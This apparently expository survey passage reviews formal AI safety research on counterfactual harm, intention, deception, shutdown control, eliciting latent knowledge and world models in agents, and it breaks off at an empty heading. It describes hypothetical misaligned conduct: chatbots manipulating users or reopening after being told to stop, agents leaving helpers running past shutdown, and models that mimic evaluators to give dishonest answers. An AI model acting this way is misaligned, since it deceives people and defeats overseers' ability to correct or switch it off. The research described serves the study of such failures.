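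Once a model includes an agent, researchers can try to define the terms that ethics and law apply to agents. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, began with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

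They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action in the same case, with all the same background circumstances:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. With "no treatment" as the default and survival worth 1, the treatments compare like this:

| | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |
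| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore do more harm in exchange for an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent instead maximize utility − λ × harm, where a larger λ makes it more reluctant to do harm.

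Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10, whatever the size of the penalty, because it penalizes that option for the risk Alice was already taking. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment, which an assistant that penalizes harm never does.

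Richens and colleagues proved that scoring outcomes differently, such as by counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, cannot achieve the same result in every environment. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which the objective favours needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains. For example, if the two treatments' effects are swapped, treatment 1 becomes the one that kills. The survival rates stay at 80%, so the agent's scores do not change and it keeps choosing treatment 1.

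They also tried the definition on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a dose with a 2% smaller average effect reduced expected harm by 90%.

Dawid's old objection applies fully to these figures. A trial can show that 80% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without it. The treatment might have killed nobody who would have lived without it, or it might have killed 20% of all patients while saving 50%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) faces the same problem with software that advises human experts. It defines harm as an expert getting wrong, with the software's help, what they would have got right alone. Its method needs extra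 assumptions to estimate or even bound this harm from data.

Statisticians at the Swiss university EPFL doubt that the counterfactual definition of harm is needed. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that in uncontroversial settings it leads to the same decisions as a definition based only on what experiments can measure. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a critique titled *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments. When the treatments are compared in pairs under the counterfactual definition, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

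Such a circle can arise when one counts the people harmed. Suppose three equally common types of patient rank the outcomes of the treatments, from best to worst, as C-B-A, A-C-B and B-A-C. Switching everyone from A to B helps two types and harms one, and so does switching from B to C, or from C back to A. Richens and colleagues can avoid the circle by comparing every treatment with the same default, which gives each treatment a single number for harm. But the ranking may then depend on the chosen default. They suggest a placebo when judging a drug and standard practice when judging a negligent doctor.

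The default also has to separate doing harm from failing to help. If a man buys golf clubs for a friend and then keeps them, the friend is worse off than if he had handed them over, but few people would call this harm. Pre-emption is another standard difficulty, because a poisoner seems to harm the victim even if a second poisoner would otherwise have struck a minute later. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition designed to handle these problems. It uses a default level of utility instead of a default action and considers whether the action actually caused the bad outcome. Richens and colleagues replied that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for most machine learning models. For pre-emption and similar cases, they added a version of their own definition that measures harm along particular causal paths.

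An agent may also be mistaken about the harm it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved bounds on how much harm an AI expects a decision to cause. These bounds can be calculated from the AI's behaviour alone.

### What an agent intends

Unlike harm, which can be accidental, manipulation and deception usually imply a purpose. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had that other action also guaranteed the outcome.

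In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 20 to Bob, so he gains 80 from the fire. If he were going to receive the 100 anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone (100 rather than 80), so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain more by burning the garage (80 rather than 0), so he did not intend to destroy the car.

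An agent may act for several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone. Suppose Alice gives 10 to charity because she wants to help, to look good and to save tax, and each of these is worth 6 to her. Donating gains her 8. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 6, and she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 12, and she would not. The full definition therefore uses the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would be enough to change the agent's choice. Each of Alice's three reasons belongs to such a set, but the charity newsletter she also receives belongs to none. The definition applies the same condition to the circumstances in which the agent brings an outcome about, so an agent does not intend what would have happened by luck.

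For a policy π, an alternative policy π′ and a set of outcomes Y, the central condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π]

Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. Unlike the incentive, intention does not require the agent to be optimal. It depends on the agent's beliefs, so if a man driving to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend that death.

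The definition of intention excludes side effects even when the agent is sure of them. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance does not, by this definition, intend to kill the passengers. Many legal systems would treat the deaths as intended, and the legal scholar Hal Ashton had listed such side effects among the things a definition of intent for algorithms should allow for. Ward and colleagues accept this limitation and aim to define only what lawyers call direct intent.

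### Testing for intention

A trained system's beliefs and utility can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They first applied this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the agent learned to run to the right. It still ran right when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin made no difference to its policy, so it did not intend to get the coin, or at least the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places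 did change course, so it intended to get the coin.

For language models, the researchers intervened by changing the prompt. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, the researchers instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but kept going if the user said "apple". When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, so it also intended the intermediate step.

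One of these demonstrations gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so on a naive reading, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the substance, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence also gave the model new information, which is hard to avoid when the only way to intervene is to write something in the prompt.

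### From intention to deception

A 2023 study of lie detection in language models left intention out of its definition of lying because the term had no clear meaning for such systems. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, published the same year, Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt defined deception as intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold.

The definition correctly excludes honest mistakes, because someone who passes on a false report in good faith shares the false belief. It also excludes results that come about by luck. Suppose a spy sends submarines false signals to lure them into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine picks the wrong route at random, the spy wanted that result but deceived nobody. The definition seems less suited to flattery, because a system that confirms a listener's existing false belief may not cause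 any false belief, even if it clearly represents the truth internally.

### When a person can switch the system off

Deception matters most when it prevents people from correcting a system. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what it would take for a person to be in control of whether an AI keeps running. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It could talk users out of leaving, or open a new window after they ask it to stop. The diagram contains this chain:

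agent's first decision → person's request → agent's second decision → shutdown → person's utility

Write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for shutdown itself, which includes any other agents that the system has created. U is the person's utility, with 0 as the neutral level, and o is whatever the person knows when deciding whether to make the request. Carey and Everitt state three conditions:

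- Obedience: the system always shuts down on request, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the person makes the request whenever shutdown would be better, that is, whenever E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o].
- Caution: shutting the system down would not leave the person below the neutral level on average, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Together these guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0:

1. Suppose that for some o the person expected less utility than shutdown would bring, so E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o].
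2. By vigilance, the person would then request shutdown, and by obedience the system would shut down.
3. But once the system has shut down, the person's utility is exactly what shutdown brings, so the two sides are equal. This contradicts the first step.
4. Therefore E[U | o] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | o] for every o that can occur. Averaging over o gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and by caution the right-hand side is at least 0.

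Caution is the least obvious condition. Without it, a system could make itself indispensable. If the person's utility would be −5 with the system running and −8 with it switched off, a vigilant person lets it run and is harmed, even though the system would have obeyed an instruction to shut down.

The conditions deal well with a loophole in some earlier proposals, where an agent accepts its own shutdown but leaves copies or helpers running. Such an agent is not obedient, because S = 0 requires the helpers to stop too. Carey and Everitt compared four methods for building a system that meets the conditions:

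| Method | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | receives compensating reward after a shutdown request, so it gains nothing by preventing one | may create helpers that do not shut down |
| Causal indifference | prepares for either request, and plans as if it could not affect which one comes | has no incentive to keep the person properly informed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | serves the person's preferences while learning them | may ignore instructions if the person is irrational or its initial assumptions are wrong |
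| Constrained optimization | pursues any goal that leaves the three conditions satisfied | needs the person's utility function to check vigilance and caution |

Carey and Everitt proposed constrained optimization but admitted that designers who knew the person's utility function could have the system maximize it directly, and would then have much less need for an off switch. They hoped that approximations would be good enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects.

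A system could also benefit people without obeying them, if it worked out what they wanted and shut down at the right times. For example, a chatbot could manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. The users would get the right result, but they would not be in control. If a user came to care about being obeyed, the chatbot would fail that user. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property that Alex Turner had called non-obstruction. Non-obstruction means that if people's values and requests changed, they would still do at least as well as if the system shut down, provided the change did not make them less vigilant.

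The conditions still permit some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the overall outcome is better than shutdown, a vigilant person has no need to object. Nate Soares and colleagues' original 2015 description of corrigibility rules this out because it forbids any attempt to manipulate the programmers. Carey and Everitt chose conditions on behaviour because these are easier to test than an agent's intentions.

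Vigilance is also demanding, because it must hold with probability 1 and requires constant supervision. A person who does not know what the system will do can be vigilant only by switching it off too often. Knowing this would allow fewer interruptions, but the best source of that knowledge may be the system itself.

### Asking an AI what it knows

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, stated the problem in terms of causal influence diagrams and proved a limit on what training can achieve.

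One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It sees a question and a report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the diagram has information links from both to its answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor the developers observe it. The developers cannot base rewards on something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. The AI may still be able to work out from the measurements whether the sun was shining.

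Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a map that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. The agent is robustly capable if each of those policies is optimal. For instance, if a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable agent that learns of this infers the wind from its other measurements instead. An agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions needs optimal policies only for those distributions.

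To define honesty, they use two models with the same variables, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent represents it. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

An honest answer is the agent's best guess, while a truthful answer is correct. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under conditions taken from Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem on world models, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer. This seems to offer a way to encourage honesty, because developers can reward true answers to questions they can check.

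The difficulty is what the agent learns from this training. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code works, using only code that the engineer can judge correctly. The model later sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

| | Working code (training) | Obvious bug (training) | Subtle bug (later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's verdict | works | faulty | works |
| Honest model | works | faulty | faulty |
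| Model that predicts the engineer | works | faulty | works |

Friedl and colleagues call the model in the last row an evaluation simulator. Throughout training it gives the same answers as the honest model and earns the same reward. Neither scoring the answers nor adding more examples of the same kind can separate the two. If the training procedure does not favour any agent over another when both are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce either model. The theorem therefore states that no such procedure can guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it. The CoinRun agent is a simpler case, since running to the right and getting the coin earned the same reward until the coin was moved.

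If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, an agent gets more reward by matching the evaluator than by telling the truth, so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes, which the agent cannot learn to predict, do not necessarily have this effect.

The main theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely, and a practical method might succeed by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions. The most promising one to give up is indifference, the assumption that developers have no preference between models that give the same answers. If developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings, they could prefer the honest model even when its answers matched those of a dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide this feedback. However, someone would have to find those beliefs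 in the network and be sure that they were the right ones. Everitt and Hutter met the same obstacle in 2019 when they considered calculating rewards from an agent's beliefs.

Developers could also settle for a high probability of honesty, but they would need evidence about which kind of model tends to result from training, which the theorem doesn't provide. Or they could improve the evaluator. Better tools might let people check more of an AI's answers, just as a telescope let Johann Galle see Neptune in 1846 after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. However, Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

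The problem would be harder without the assumption that the developers and the agent share the same variables. An advanced AI might divide up the world differently and have no variable for what a person is asking about, and it is unclear what an honest answer would then be.

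## From incentives to world models and goals, 2023 to 2026

An incentive test describes the policies that would score best on an objective. The trained network may score far worse than those policies. It may also be good at pursuing something other than the objective, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. A causal influence diagram of its training levels, where the coin was always at that end, would contain the chain

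agent's moves → agent's position → coin collected → reward

The incentive tests correctly show that the agent has a reason to collect the coin. But "go to the coin" and "go to the end" produce the same moves in these levels, so both are optimal, and the diagram gives no basis for choosing between them. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene on the coin's position and leave the rest of the level unchanged, as the experimenters did.

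In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) warns against assuming that a system trained by reinforcement learning will adopt its reward as its own goal. Often it doesn't, especially when it is used in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. Levine considers a theory that could predict a system's goals from its training one of the important advances still to be made.

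The DeepMind researchers also lacked such a theory, and instead asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well in many different circumstances. This replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with an assumption about how competent it is, and researchers can at least try to measure competence.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent that can cope with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They measured how well an agent copes by its regret, δ, which is the best policy's expected utility minus that of the agent's policy.

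The theorem is about a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, and it has several conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This holds for most prediction and classification tasks, but not for a robot or a game-playing agent.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so that adapting is not trivial.
- The researcher knows the utility function and has a list of variables that includes every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
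- The agent has low regret after every "local" change and every random mixture of such changes. A local change replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone, for example by fixing it or flipping it. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts.

The agent is allowed to know what has changed, which makes its task easier. An agent that had to discover the change itself would therefore need at least the same knowledge.

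The proof infers unknown probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a doctor decides whether to give everyone on a ward a painkiller. The painkiller is worth 3 to a patient with inflammation and −1 to anyone else, because of side effects. An infection may cause inflammation, but the doctor can't observe either the infection or the inflammation. A researcher who watches only the doctor's decisions wants to know p, the share of patients who would have inflammation if nobody had the infection.

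1. The researcher cures the infection in a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients, and cures both the infection and the inflammation in the rest. The doctor knows q but not who received which treatment.
2. The painkiller is now worth q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1 per patient. A doctor who knows p will start prescribing it when q passes 1/(4p).
3. The researcher varies q and sees the doctor switch at q = 1/2, so p = 1/2.
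4. The researcher repeats the exercise on a ward where everyone has the infection, again removing the inflammation from all but a fraction q. This time the doctor switches at q = 1/3, so 3/4 of infected patients have inflammation.

Infection therefore raises the rate of inflammation from 50% to 75%, so the causal graph must contain a path from infection to inflammation. The researcher has learned this without examining any patients. The doctor could switch at the right points only by knowing, in some form, what infection does.

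The full proof repeats this method, working backwards from the utility and holding every variable but one fixed, until it has recovered the whole graph and all its probabilities. The proof fails in a few finely balanced environments. For instance, a variable that affects only the spread of outcomes, and not their average, never changes the best decision, so its effect can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

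The measurement is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the doctor may lose up to 0.1 per patient, the first switch could come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, which puts p between 0.45 and 0.56. Richens and Everitt proved that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The method may then miss weak causal links, but it never adds links that don't exist. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret policies for the same changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables.

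They tested whether the method could find which of two hidden yes-or-no variables caused the other, using 1,000 randomly generated environments in which an agent made a yes-or-no decision. When the agent's regret could be as large as 30% of the original difference in value between its two options, the method still got the direction right about 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The agent was a short program that calculated the best decision and sometimes replaced it with a tolerable one. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when decisions are imperfect, but it provides no evidence about trained networks.

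The theorem also implies that known limits on causal discovery are limits on machine learning. For example, a developer who trains a classifier on pairs of features and labels usually cannot tell from those data whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Without further assumptions or data, no training method can then guarantee a classifier that is robust to changes in both.

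All this depends on the agent being robust. In CoinRun, the agent fails after a local change, moving the coin, so its behaviour is no evidence that it knows what causes reward. The 2024 theorem also excludes tasks like CoinRun, in which the agent's actions affect the environment that determines its utility. Richens and Everitt thought that this restriction mainly simplified their proofs, and in 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to such tasks, which are called mediated tasks.

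### Many goals instead of many environments

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. A general-purpose assistant can face a similar situation, because it receives new instructions all the time while how its environment works may stay much the same.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state. The agent's actions affect what happens next, with probabilities that do not change over time, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable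 probability, so δ is a relative failure rate, not a loss of utility. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings and does not require its preferences to satisfy axioms of rationality.

Richens and colleagues claim that such an agent's policy contains a world model, meaning a good estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need one, because the world is its own best model. Many successful agents since then have had no explicit model, but Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can pursue many long goals must still have learned a world model.

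The procedure for extracting the model resembles a series of bets. For example, a robot might stand next to a lever that opens a hatch with some unknown probability. An experimenter can give the robot goals and watch its first move.

1. The experimenter offers two ways to succeed. The robot can turn left first and then pull the lever 100 times, in which case the hatch must open at most r times. Or it can turn right first and pull the lever 100 times, in which case the hatch must open more than r times.
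2. The experimenter starts with r = 0 and raises it one step at a time. At first, turning right is the better bet.
3. An ideal robot starts turning left when r reaches the median number of openings in 100 pulls.
4. If that happens at r = 30, the probability is about 0.3.

The experimenter never needs to see the robot touch the lever. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

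|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, this bound rises to 0.09. Making the goals a hundred times as long lowers it to 0.009, so with long enough goals the error is small even for an agent that often fails at them.

The error limit is less useful for rare events. If P = 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the limit is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts. This is a problem for using the extracted model to check plans for safety, because the worst accidents may well be rare.

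The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals cannot be used to narrow down any transition probability. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

They tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then extracted a model from each agent's choices. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

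| Depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Asking about longer goals improves the extracted model up to a point, after which the agent's own ignorance limits its accuracy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked on average. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment tested the procedure fairly, but it did not test the more interesting claim that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

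An agent that can handle new goals may know less than one that can handle new environments. Suppose each state records whether it is raining and whether the road is wet, and both can change in the same step. To pursue any goal in this environment, the agent only needs the probabilities of the four combinations. But if somebody builds a roof over the road, the agent needs to know that rain wets the road, and not the reverse.

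### What behaviour leaves open

Both theorems require the observer to know the agent's goal. Planning combines a goal with a world model to produce a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, using a policy and a goal to infer the world model. But Levine points out that an observer cannot infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or dislike cheese and believe it is on the right.

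This matters for goal misgeneralisation, where the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. Someone who assumed the CoinRun agent wanted the coin would have to conclude that it had strange beliefs about where the coin was.

An agent can have the right goal but wrong beliefs. Levine's example is a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant of their theorem for such cases. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. The variant has to assume that the agent has a world model, whereas the original theorem proved it.

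Levine also notes that the 2024 theorem does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues accept much the same limit for their theorem. The information must be somewhere in the network, since the network computes the policy, but the agent might not use it to plan.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, examines how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment. It assumes that the agent acts on a world model, and derives bounds on what the agent will do there from its past behaviour, which isn't enough to predict its actions exactly.

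Suppose an AI that recommends drugs has learned from a hospital where 80% of patients eat before taking drug A, and drug A cures 75% of those who do. The hospital then makes everyone eat first. This changes nothing for the 80% who already ate, and their cures amount to 60% of all patients. The other 20% had chosen not to eat and may differ in other ways, so the AI might expect drug A to cure anywhere from none to all of them. Its estimate of drug A's overall cure rate could therefore be anything from 60% to 80%. If drug B always cures 50%, an AI that maximizes cures will recommend A. If drug B cures 70%, nobody can predict which drug it will recommend.

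Watching the AI for longer in the original hospital would not narrow the range. Narrowing it would require testing the AI after the change or looking inside it to find its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on latent knowledge also leaves the second option open.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2024) proposed a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal, which could help when a trained system's goal is uncertain. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the system's choices, one assuming that it pursues the goal with some reliability and the other assuming that it chooses at random.

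For a single decision D with k options, a policy π and a goal described by a utility U, the measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(D | observations) − log(1/k) ]

The average is over the system's actual behaviour. The comparison policy π_β picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), so β sets how reliably the policy pursues the goal. For several decisions, one adds up the corresponding terms. When the goal is unknown, one can search a set of candidate utility functions for whichever best predicts the system's behaviour.

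Take a mouse that can see which of two squares holds the cheese, with each square equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the possible results run from 0 to 1 bit:

| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | 1 |
| goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| always goes right | 0 |

The mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 1. The CoinRun agent's goal was ambiguous in the same way during training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a particular goal unless the test situations separate that goal from the alternatives. The measure also depends on having a good model of the environment, and the published experiments were small.

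In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) studied how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has, and an ordinary benchmark score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The researchers used subtasks to separate a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. The main tasks involved stacking blocks and required gathering information, mental effort, and carrying out a plan. A model might have to measure blocks with a noisy instrument, decide which ones make the tallest tower, and then build it. Testing each part separately measures the model's abilities, which can be used to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used them fully. As an invented example, suppose random play builds towers of 10 centimetres,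 the model's abilities should allow 20, and it builds 16. The model has then achieved 60% of the possible improvement over random play.

Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its task performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual results are out of date, but the method is still current. One weakness is that a model might do well on the parts of a task but badly on the whole because combining them is a separate skill. A lack of ability would then be misread as a lack of effort.

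Neither approach involves looking inside the system. Raghu Arghal and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model that had to find its way across a grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. Looking inside is useful because behaviour alone may not show whether an agent that moves away from its goal has stopped pursuing it or is wrong about where the goal is.

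### Average performance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers agents that do reasonably well at every goal in a large family, never choose at random, and see everything relevant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three conditions.

Nayebi also uses bets. Suppose an agent chooses between two options that succeed with probabilities 1/2 + m and 1/2 − m, and it picks the worse one with probability w. The share of the achievable success that it loses is

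δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, m = 0.3 and δ = 0.75w, so an agent that loses 7.5% is choosing wrongly one time in ten. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent can choose wrongly every time and lose only 4%. Low regret therefore shows that the agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it is weak evidence that the agent can tell which of two similar chances is higher.

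Averaging over many bets gives an estimate of every transition probability, even for an agent that fails badly at some goals. The guaranteed limit on the average error of these estimates never falls below the agent's average regret, however long the goals are, so the guarantee is informative only when regret is small compared with the probabilities being estimated. In an environment with 20 states, for example, the average transition probability is 1/20. If the agent's average regret is 5%, a "model" that set every probability to zero would satisfy the guarantee.

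Nayebi also shows that recovering the effects of actions, even perfectly, does not generally determine what would have happened in a particular case had the agent acted differently. Dawid raised the same difficulty about headaches and aspirin. Richens and colleagues hope that world models extracted from agents will support safety methods based on concepts such as harm. But an extracted model would not be enough to apply the counterfactual definition of harm without further assumptions.

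When the agent cannot see the full state, the bets no longer isolate single probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi instead proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. This holds only if the tasks test those predictions, since otherwise the agent has no need to remember the difference. For example, if two corridors look identical but a door is usually open in one and usually locked in the other, a robot that bets well on the door must remember something about how it got there.

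Alfred Harwood and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy reveals about its environment when the agent has only one goal. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for an environment with n states and m actions carries n × log₂ m bits of information about that environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state, while the environment consists of 100 separate probability distributions. An agent can therefore perform one narrow task perfectly and still contain very little of a world model. The result of the 2025 theorem depends on the agent having a variety of goals.

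### A model of what, and in whose terms?

Researchers use "world model" to mean several things. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three of them in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. The first is a model that predicts observations from actions, the second predicts the agent's actions from its observations, and the third predicts actions and observations together as they actually unfold.

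A model that covers every possible course of action can be much larger than a model of one particular agent in its environment. In one example, a hidden coin gives a blurred reading at every step, and the agent can either toss it again or leave it alone. Each further reading of the same toss changes the odds that it landed heads. Since the agent could leave the coin alone indefinitely, a model that covers every course of action needs infinitely many states. If the agent always tosses again after at most two steps of waiting, a model of this agent with this coin needs only a few states, because long waits never occur.

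Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may describe only that agent's habits, not how the environment would respond if the agent behaved differently. This caution seems useful for anyone who finds a map inside a language model. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 rule out such a limited model only for agents that perform well across a wide range of changes or goals.

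In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) object that even the research on robust and general agents still mostly treats a world model as a table of transitions. A robot that pushes blocks around a table receives images rather than a list of blocks and positions, so it first has to work out which objects there are and how they relate, such as one block leaning on another. Learning what usually follows an action also differs from learning the action's effect if a hidden factor influences both the action and the result.

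Their criticism applies to both DeepMind theorems, which start from the researcher's list of variables or states. A model extracted in those terms may not match the agent's own concepts. Levine describes early mathematical work on when two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other, but there is no general answer yet.

### Do the theorems reach language-model agents?

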